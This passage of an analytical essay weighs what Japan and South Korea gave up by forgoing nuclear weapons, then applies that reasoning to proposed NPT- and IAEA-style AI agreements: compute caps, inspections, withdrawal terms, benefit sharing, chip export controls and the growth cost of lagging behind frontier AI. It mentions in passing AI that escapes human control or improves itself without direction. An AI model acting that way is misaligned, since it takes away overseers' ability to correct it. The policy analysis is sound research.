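In Solingen's account, some East Asian leaders expected restraint to help their economies grow. If so, they did not see it as an economic sacrifice. The Japanese papers of 1974 and 1975 support a narrower version of this claim, since Japanese officials worried about reactor fuel and did not discuss export markets in general.

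### Claims that arming would be cheap

The cost of a bomb became an election issue in Japan in July 2025, when a candidate for the upper house of parliament said that "nuclear armament is cheap". *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* (Nishida, 2025) answers that claim. Nishida, a professor at Nagasaki University, sympathises with the view that the only country to have suffered atomic bombing must never build nuclear weapons, but wanted to set that view aside and compare costs and benefits.

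Nishida says the benefit would be to close a "deterrence gap" between the protection Japan thinks it needs and the protection it believes the United States provides. He weighs this against four drawbacks. Japan would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to test a weapon, and could face sanctions. The government would have to find sites for production and testing, and local opposition had already helped to stop a missile-defence system. The first weapons would be few and vulnerable, so an enemy might strike before they were ready. Finally, a force that could survive an attack would need several kinds of delivery system, and Japan could not pay for them by cutting its conventional forces.

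Nishida concludes that arming would be worthwhile only if the gap became extremely large or, in practice, if the alliance with the United States collapsed. He adds that a credible force takes so long to build that Japan would have to start well before it needed one, but that starting early without American approval could itself damage the alliance and widen the gap.

Nishida gives no monetary figures. If Japan spent as much on nuclear weapons as Britain does, its arsenal would cost about $12.6 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of its GDP, and increase its defence budget by roughly a fifth. The candidate's claim is therefore defensible for the running cost of an established arsenal. It is less so for the first twenty years, when Japan would have to build everything at once and might not get American missiles as Britain did.

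Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of people or more want their country to have nuclear weapons. There too, other countries' reactions would probably cost more than the arsenal itself. An arsenal costing 0.3 per cent of GDP would take nearly $6 billion a year. South Korea exported about $700 billion of goods in 2025, and roughly two-thirds of that value was added at home. If sanctions or nervous customers reduced those exports by 5 per cent, the country would lose about $23 billion, or 1.2 per cent of GDP, which is four times the cost of the arsenal. A loss of 12 per cent of GDP, as in Iran, would be close to $230 billion a year.

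Allies might treat South Korea much more gently than they treated Iran. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. Foreign companies also depend on South Korean memory chips and ships, so broad sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them. But South Korea relies on trade far more than India did in 1998, and China might retaliate whatever the United States decided.

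The cost of losing reactor fuel is easier to estimate. South Korea's reactors produce about 190 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At $12 per million British thermal units, a modern gas-fired power station would burn about $84 of imported gas to produce each megawatt-hour, while a reactor uses about $7 of nuclear fuel. Replacing all the nuclear power would therefore cost an extra $14 billion to $15 billion a year, or nearly 0.8 per cent of GDP. This is close to the 0.7 per cent that Japan paid when its reactors were offline after Fukushima. If gas cost $30, a price that Asian buyers paid at times in 2022, the cost would be about 2 per cent of GDP. It would be higher if South Korea did not have enough gas-fired stations and had to ration electricity. Japan would lose less because it now gets less of its electricity from reactors.

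These costs would be delayed. A South Korean government that announced a bomb would have at least a year to negotiate with its fuel suppliers before many reactors had to shut down, because the reactors could run on fuel already in the country.

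## 2022 to 2026: AI agreements modelled on the nuclear bargain

Japan and South Korea agreed not to build nuclear weapons but kept their reactors. People who want international limits on AI have looked for a similar arrangement, in which states give up something dangerous and keep most of what is useful. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", a remark that Robichaud discusses in Asterisk. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

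Copying the IAEA would ask less of states than copying the NPT, because admitting inspectors means giving up some privacy, while the NPT commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes both. Its agency would monitor safeguards, promote access to AI and share the benefits. It could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI development, and treats the NPT, with its inspectors, and the ban on chemical weapons as the two strongest precedents for binding limits.

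Robichaud thinks inspections would be difficult because nobody has agreed which AI activities are unsafe, whereas IAEA inspectors know which nuclear activities could lead to a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that independent tests can show whether a model would help someone to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It adds that although a trained model may be only software, inspectors can detect the expensive equipment and heavy energy use that training requires. This is a good answer for existing models, but a treaty that forbids dangerous models has the much harder task of identifying them before anyone trains them.

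The proposals differ most in who has to give up what. Frontier AI below means the most capable models at a given time.

| Bargain | Who gives up what | What they keep | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ban | Every state gives up superintelligence | Ordinary AI, including AI they build themselves | A treaty with no nuclear-weapon states |
| Access without development | Most states leave frontier AI to a few others | The use of AI that others build and control | Buying reactors and fuel from abroad |
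| Exclusion | Some states go without advanced AI | Older or weaker AI | Being refused reactors as well as bombs |

### A ban on superintelligence for everyone

A universal ban would cost least if superintelligence were largely separate from the AI that people already use, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is. They borrow a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who think arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones, and when the economy and the armed forces do not depend on it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access is more likely to expose secrets when the technology is widespread.

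AI in general fails both parts of the test, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all of it to fail. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish, because with current methods it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can spot. No economy depends on superintelligence, because nobody has built it. They accept that the project would become harder to distinguish if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less computing power.

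The economic part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because a state that forgoes something it never had keeps its existing income but still loses whatever it would have gained. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate that gain or propose any compensation. They think the benefits of restraint outweigh what a state gives up, since a race could bring war between the great powers, an AI that nobody controls, or a dangerous concentration of power in the winning country.

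They illustrate the choice with a simple game. Two rival states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back when

*10p ≥ 1 + p*, or *p ≥ 1/9*

A government therefore needs only an 11 per cent chance that its rival will cooperate for restraint to be the better choice, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to building superintelligence alone. If that value were 9, the government would need a 50 per cent chance of cooperation. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The value should include any economic gain from superintelligence, so the case for restraint without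 compensation depends on that gain being small compared with the danger.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal for a universal ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement with commentary, including a preamble modelled on the NPT's.

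The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Developers could give an existing model up to 10²³ operations of further training.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, to prevent secret training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, a realistic rate for training, they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore break the monitoring rules without being noticed, but could hardly train a prohibited model.

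The draft also restricts research, because better methods achieve the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would be as effective as one 27 times larger today, so the limit would do little to restrict capability. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods on an approved list.

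These rules would place some restrictions on ordinary AI. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the agreement allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. But by Scher and colleagues' figures, training two widely available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took four to five times as much computation as the limit allows. Nobody could legally train a successor on that scale without an exception. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they set the computation limit low to be safe. A similar rule in the NPT would have banned large power reactors because nobody could tell in advance which were dangerous. This uncertainty makes the clean separation that Katzke and Futerman describe hard to turn into a rule.

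Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. They do not quantify these losses, although the halt could last for decades. They also warn that delay would make the plan more intrusive. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and those controls would reach ordinary users.

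In return, states that join would get access to computing facilities for permitted uses, and possibly help with security. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. The council could invite other members later. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before any monitored training run could start, so a Brazilian company training a medium-sized model would need permission from Washington and Beijing. The ban treats all states alike, but its administration would be more unequal than that of nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA oversees with a board of 35 countries.

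### How the limits would end

A limit that lasts five years costs much less than one that lasts fifty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when governments should relax a limit on training, assuming China and the members of NATO have all signed. Finke examined earlier agreements, including the NPT, and found that none lists the conditions under which its restrictions would end for everyone. They mainly set out how a single state may leave.

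Finke argues that a condition for relaxing the limit should track the real danger, leave governments in control of their own decisions, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but AI companies could spend the last year preparing to race again. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

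Finke recommends a compromise in which the limit would first run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. Finke bases the notice period on the possibility that a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to build a large data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before it was ready.

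Finke is unusually direct about the cost, and assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth. Suppose, as an invented example, that it would raise growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year. A limit that prevented all of that increase would leave income about 18 per cent lower after ten years than it could have been. Finke's limit would prevent only part of it, because research into better methods could continue. Still, governments that signed would believe they were giving up a great deal, as the West Germans who worried about spin-off would have in 1967.

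Finke does not propose to pay governments for this sacrifice. It is tolerable because it may end and because a government can withdraw. This addresses one complaint of critics in Bonn, who disliked renouncing the bomb for all time. The NPT was also temporary at first, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so a government might doubt that a temporary limit on AI would stay temporary.

Finke also assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating would be a bad reputation. A bad reputation matters most to a country that wants to keep trading, and Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would continue to gain from trading with states without it. If they did not, a bad reputation would be a weaker penalty for a country that broke away.

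### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Other proposals accept that some states will keep the dangerous technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, discusses autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. He observes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He would therefore let a few states develop the weapons, which would give those states a reason to stop others from doing so. The other states would get security guarantees.

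Trager proposes no economic compensation, which may be reasonable when a state is giving up only a weapon. Security guarantees worked in much the same way for Japan and West Germany. But a state that gave up frontier AI would also lose a civil technology, which a promise of military protection does not replace.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a different incentive in *The IAEA Solution*, a mathematical model of two rivals developing a risky technology. The trailing rival agrees not to pursue it, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. They show that such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

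The follower would have little reason to trust an offer of money alone. After several years without research, it would be too far behind to resume the race, so the leader could stop paying. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A much simpler example than theirs, with invented figures, illustrates this. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that the follower gives up 5 to race. The leader can share technology worth 40 to the follower, but loses 20 by sharing it because its lead shrinks.

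| Follower's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the follower | Leader's expected loss from a race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | Sharing costs the leader more than a race would, so it stops, and the follower races |
| 30% | 25 | 30 | Both prefer the pact |
| 48% | 43 | 48 | The follower would rather race than take technology worth 40 |

This is discouraging for AI agreements. Finke puts the leading American models about seven months ahead of China's, which may be too close for China to accept such an offer. Most other countries are so far behind that their threat to start racing would not worry the leader. They would have to rely on the leader's goodwill, as Brazil's delegate complained in 1967 about peaceful nuclear explosions. A middle power with a few strong AI companies might have more to bargain with, but the model does not give the limits in months or years,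 so it is hard to say which countries would qualify.

The leader also has to find technology that is valuable to the follower but of little use for building what the pact forbids. Trager notes that critics of the nuclear bargain think civil assistance led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. India's use of a Canadian reactor shows how that can happen. Permitted and forbidden uses could overlap more with AI, because the same chips and engineers can serve a hospital or a frontier laboratory.

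Several writers have adapted the NPT more directly to AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare ways of governing dangerous technologies and propose an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share its benefits. They also note that a state whose economy grows quickly because of AI may turn the extra income into military power. If so, the states that abstained from advanced AI would need protection as well as a share of the income.

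*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a study in which Klein and Patrick consider the NPT's conditional access to technology as a model for AI. None of these proposals specifies how large the share of benefits should be, and Article IV of the NPT was similarly vague.

### Exclusion as a penalty

Nobody seems to have proposed that a state should voluntarily go without advanced AI altogether. The published plans impose this on states that refuse to join. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar countries outside the agreement from owning or operating AI chips that might, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. Those countries would face export controls first, then sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt their projects. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, would have its members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together withhold essential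 inputs from non-members.

These plans can persuade countries to join only if exclusion would leave them worse off than membership. A country might then join even if it would have been better off with no agreement, as in Verdier's model of the NPT.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips without offering anything in return, and China has not agreed to forgo anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including overseas ones, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026).

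### The charge of hierarchy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz warns that arrangements run by a club of technologically advanced states risk dividing the world into ranks or deepening existing divisions, and notes that critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. India's complaint about "atomic apartheid" was an early example of this criticism.

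In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

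This comparison explains why the two leaders might agree with each other, but not why other states should accept their terms. Many states tolerated the nuclear hierarchy because they had no prospect of building a bomb or were protected by an ally's. What they gave up was also mostly limited to a weapon, whereas AI may be a general-purpose technology, in which case a lower rank could affect a country's whole economy. The objection to hierarchy is strongest against agreements that give most states access to AI but reserve its development for a few. It applies less to a universal ban, though the Chinese and American vetoes in the 2025 draft would clearly be open to it.

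Hatz thinks the analogy still has some use despite these problems. Nuclear history can supply warnings, as the Baruch Plan does, and can make ambitious ideas seem worth discussing even where the technologies differ. Forgoing nuclear weapons cost Japan little, but this modest defence of the analogy gives governments no reason to expect that giving up frontier AI would be similarly inexpensive.

### What governments have proposed

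Governments have so far concentrated on information and testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and safety institutes or similar bodies in seven places, including Japan and the European Union. Contributors from 33 countries worked on an international scientific report on AI safety, published in January 2025. None of these efforts required a state to refrain from building a model.

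On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China as well as Brazil, Japan, Germany and South Korea.

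The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A strict rule on human control could eventually prohibit some systems, especially those that improve themselves. But as announced, the compact resembles the IAEA more than the NPT, because it sets no limit on training or capability and does not divide states into those that may build frontier AI and those that may not.

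Some American legislators want their country to forgo AI capability. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes a milder discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither is law. Unlike the NPT, both would restrain the country that is furthest ahead in AI.

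## 2025 and 2026: whether forgoing advanced AI could be as cheap

Four conditions kept the economic penalty of forgoing nuclear weapons small. A government could give up the bomb and keep its reactors. Nuclear technology was a minor part of the economy, so when Japan had to do without its reactors, its extra fuel bill came to less than 1 per cent of GDP. Foreign suppliers mostly kept selling reactors and fuel to countries that accepted their rules. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had an American promise of protection in place of an arsenal, though Brazil did not.

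Forgoing advanced AI would probably be cheap too if the same conditions held, which depends on what a state gives up. It could do without superintelligence, use frontier AI that others develop instead of developing its own, or have no advanced AI at all. The third option is very different from the other two.

### The general-purpose objection

When asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recommended an international body for AI, with the IAEA as a guide. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in June 2025, rejects the comparison. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that suppliers cannot easily withhold it, and that its value increases incrementally.

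Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons. Even armed forces use it largely for work such as logistics and maintenance. A treaty that restricted AI in general would therefore restrict much more of the economy than the NPT did.

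The peaceful and harmful uses of AI are also hard to separate. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a system that helps chemists find a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They contrast this with nuclear work, where they see a clear line between peaceful and military uses. They overstate that contrast when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan built its reprocessing plants to make reactor fuel. Still, nuclear material is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

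AI does not yet contribute as much to the economy as its range of uses suggests. In *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026), an essay that a Chinese news site credits to Huxiu, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that the technology industry has grown quickly without making most other industries much more efficient. A state that gave up AI today might lose little this year. But the agreement would be meant to last for decades, so how much AI contributes in the 2030s and 2040s matters far more.

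The second part of the AI Frontiers argument concerns supply. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few countries can make either. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have brought large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can achieve more with fewer chips. A trained model is software, so anyone who has a copy can make more. The commentary concludes that export controls can give the leading country a few years' advantage but cannot lock others out.

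If suppliers can withhold AI, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each member's access is less secure. Suppliers that cannot withhold AI also cannot cut off a country that has stopped developing its own.

Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the benefit of AI varies with how well it performs. The AI Frontiers commentary treats this as a reason not to copy nuclear treaties, since AI has no obvious threshold that a treaty could prohibit countries from crossing. But it is also reassuring, because a country with the second-best model loses only the difference in benefit between that model and the best one.

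### A ban on superintelligence alone

The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Katzke and Futerman rely on that exception to argue for banning superintelligence and leaving most economic uses of AI alone. They also suggest that several narrow systems, each better than people at one kind of task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of one system with general human ability.

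A ban on superintelligence could be cheap if narrow AI systems can provide most of AI's economic benefits. A hospital could use AI to read scans, and a bank could use it to detect fraud, without either needing a system that outperforms people at everything.

The cost depends on how far below superintelligence the limit has to be. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds a system with general human ability that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. A system that could do the work of AI researchers could presumably do much other skilled work, so their ban would rule out some of the most valuable ordinary uses of AI along with superintelligence. Companies could keep using existing models, which many have barely begun to do, so the loss would grow gradually.

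The US government has also made the word "superintelligence" less precise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents and to propose a legal definition within 60 days, according to Huxiu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) accordingly calls the chips that companies use for present-day AI "super intelligence" chips. A treaty that banned superintelligence in this sense would ban AI altogether. Negotiators would need a definition based on something measurable, such as the computation used in training, and would again have to decide where to set the limit.

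Katzke and Futerman's argument also contains a tension. They think superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast. If progress were gradual, other countries would learn the same methods and keep up. A country would then lose little by holding back, because it could catch up later, but there would also be less reason for a ban. A sudden leap would strengthen the case for a ban, but the ban would then mean giving up the largest potential gains.

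Those gains count only if people stay in control of the system. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. If extinction counts as zero income, superintelligence would have to raise income by more than 11 per cent in the other 90 per cent of cases to leave average income unchanged. Hardly anyone values survival only for the income it brings, so the gain needed to justify the risk is much larger. The economic penalty is therefore only a small part of the decision on a universal ban, as it was for governments that joined the NPT because they feared nuclear war.

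### The case that access is enough

A state that let others develop frontier AI could still use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best argument that using a technology matters more than inventing it. In an interview with The Wire China, he divides technological change into invention, the first practical application, and diffusion (the spread of that application among users). Governments pay most attention to the first two, but Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that diffusion decides which countries gain economic power.

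Machine tools are Ding's clearest example. In the late nineteenth century Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and made very sophisticated machines. But American manufacturers adopted machine tools across nearly all their industries. By 1907 they had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German manufacturers. Ding attributes this to American technical schools, which trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and to common standards for parts such as screw threads. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and German mechanical engineers had weak links with industry, as Ding explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022).

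Diffusion also takes a long time. In a South China Morning Post interview, which a blog reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electricity began to raise American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo. If AI spread as slowly, a country could let others lead for several years and still gain most of the benefit. Japan did something similar when its companies licensed the transistor.

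Recent evidence from Britain supports the idea that access to a technology is not the main obstacle to using it. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 44 per cent of British firms with at least 250 employees used AI by 2025, compared with 24 per cent of firms with fewer than ten. Firms of every size could buy much the same AI services. The paper also finds that adoption went together with good management, especially the setting of targets, and that this link was stronger for AI than for other technologies. This is an association, so good management may not be what causes firms to adopt AI.

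Firms can gain a lot from adopting AI built elsewhere. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large Chinese online marketplace that added AI tools to the software used by its sellers, who had not developed any of the AI themselves. The study covered firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and compared those that adopted the tools with similar ones that did not. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent, mostly through more orders, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains.

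A country that relies on foreign AI is in a weaker position than these sellers. A marketplace normally earns more when its sellers do, so it has good reason to keep the tools working, while a foreign government may have reasons to withdraw them. The supplier could also take much of the gain by raising its fees, and higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profits.

Two studies of programmers suggest why a country might not need the best model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and colleagues did not reverse a larger share of them. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads, according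 to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Some simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in software. Assume that writing code is 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and review take as long as before. The total work falls to

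*0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77*

of what it was, so the same staff can release 30 per cent more programs. If a newer model doubled the speed of coding again, releases would rise by only another 9 per cent. A country that had to use the older model would lose that 9 per cent, even though its model was half as fast. The 36 per cent is not a measurement. It is the share that reproduces the study's result.

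But a newer model might also do the design, testing and review. Countries with that model would then no longer face the bottleneck, and the others would quickly fall behind. Neither study compared programmers using the newest models with those using slightly older ones, which is the comparison that matters most here.

Countries that do not develop frontier AI can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many such models were only one generation behind the best. The leading open-weight models now come from China, and Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. AI Frontiers argues that if such models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile advanced chips.

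Ding's history has one important limit as a guide to AI. An American factory that bought a machine tool in 1890 owned it, and no foreign government could switch it off. Much of today's AI runs in the supplier's data centres, and customers use it over the internet, so they can lose access in a day.

### How secure the access is

A government deciding whether to rely on foreign AI for the next twenty years would have seen American rules on AI chips change three times between January 2025 and November 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it while introducing new controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

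The licence requirement in the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. It applies to data centres that give those companies more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. Running at half their maximum speed, those chips could in about a month carry out the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would allow. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take them about 40 years. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power in one place to train a modest model, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier one.

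The rule also affects countries it does not target. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because the chips might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, so a Brazilian cloud company needs American permission to import chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without it. West German and Italian officials feared this kind of unequal treatment in 1967, but they could ask for better terms because they were negotiating a treaty. Brazil has made no agreement about AI that would entitle it to better terms.

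The effect on Chinese developers may be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the developer Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take 12 months or more per release if it loses all its overseas computing.

American companies are restricting access too. Some Chinese developers have used distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, and that these defences and the chip rule are delaying new models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. A buyer of AI has to worry about the supplier's commercial interests as well as the supplier's government, which was the main worry in the nuclear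 case.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* is right that this is serious for the companies. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, only two months more than Finke's estimate. A developer that is nine months late may lose most of its customers, but a factory may lose little by using a nine-month-old model. The economy can do reasonably well even if its AI companies do badly, just as South Korea prospered without enriching its own uranium.

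The US effort to slow down Chinese AI companies also affects countries without AI developers, because the open-weight models they could fall back on come largely from those companies. Nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded, but the country might wait longer for the next one, and it would still need chips to run it.

Developers can also release their best models to a small group first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users when it took first place on a widely used index of AI models on 28 October 2026, nine points above the company's previous model, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Waiting a few weeks for a better model does most businesses little harm, but it could matter much more to a government trying to protect its computer networks from someone who already has the model.

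A second supplier would make access to advanced AI more secure, as Urenco did for buyers of reactor fuel. A discussion published by Harvard Kennedy School considers whether China could become one. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and the two companies could sell a complete alternative to American AI, especially in poorer countries that care about price. Countries would then have more choice, but both suppliers might attach political conditions.

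The cost of losing access to AI depends mainly on how good the substitute is. If AI had raised a country's income from 100 to 120, losing all of its AI would cut its income by 17 per cent. If downloaded models could preserve four-fifths of the benefit, income would fall to 116, a loss of about 3 per cent. Even the smaller loss is several times what Japan paid for extra fuel after Fukushima, as a share of national income.

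### Protection from an ally

An ally could offer something like the nuclear umbrella for some military uses of AI, by agreeing to share intelligence or help stop cyberattacks. But armed forces would use AI every day in planning, maintenance and logistics, and an ally that supplied the software could withdraw it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making retaliation impossible. If it could, the American nuclear umbrella would no longer protect Japan or South Korea from a country that had built superintelligence. A universal ban would remove the danger for as long as everyone obeyed it, so members would depend less on an ally's promise than on detecting violations early.

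### What a growth gap would add up to

Nobody knows how much frontier AI will add to economic growth, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If one economy grows one percentage point a year faster than another, it will be about 22 per cent ahead after 20 years, because 1.01²⁰ is 1.22. A gap of three points would put it about 81 per cent ahead. In the first case, the slower country's income is 18 per cent lower than it could have been, and in the second it is 45 per cent lower.

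These calculations assume that the slower country gets none of the growth that AI brings. A country that uses slightly older models gets most of that growth, but later. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Situation over 20 years | Penalty if AI adds 1 point a year | Penalty if AI adds 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Always nine months behind the frontier | 0.7% | 2% |
| Falls six months further behind every year | 9% | 26% |
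| Gets no benefit from AI | 18% | 45% |

A constant nine-month lag costs about as little as forgoing nuclear weapons seems to have cost, even if AI adds a great deal to growth. The danger is a lag that keeps growing. Moonshot's situation could lead to either kind of lag. If it released a model every 12 months instead of every six, and each release still caught up to the usual distance from the frontier, its users would be only about three months further behind on average. But if each release improved on the last by no more than before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed. If it had previously kept pace with the leaders, it would fall six months further behind every year.

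Another uncertainty is how long AI will keep raising growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised growth only temporarily. Electric light made workers more productive, but it stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The published version of their study, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), contrasts such inventions with general-purpose technologies and with inventions that improve research, both of which have long-lasting effects. If AI added three points a year to growth for only five years, a country that got none of the benefit would end up 14 per cent poorer than it could have been, rather than 45 per cent.

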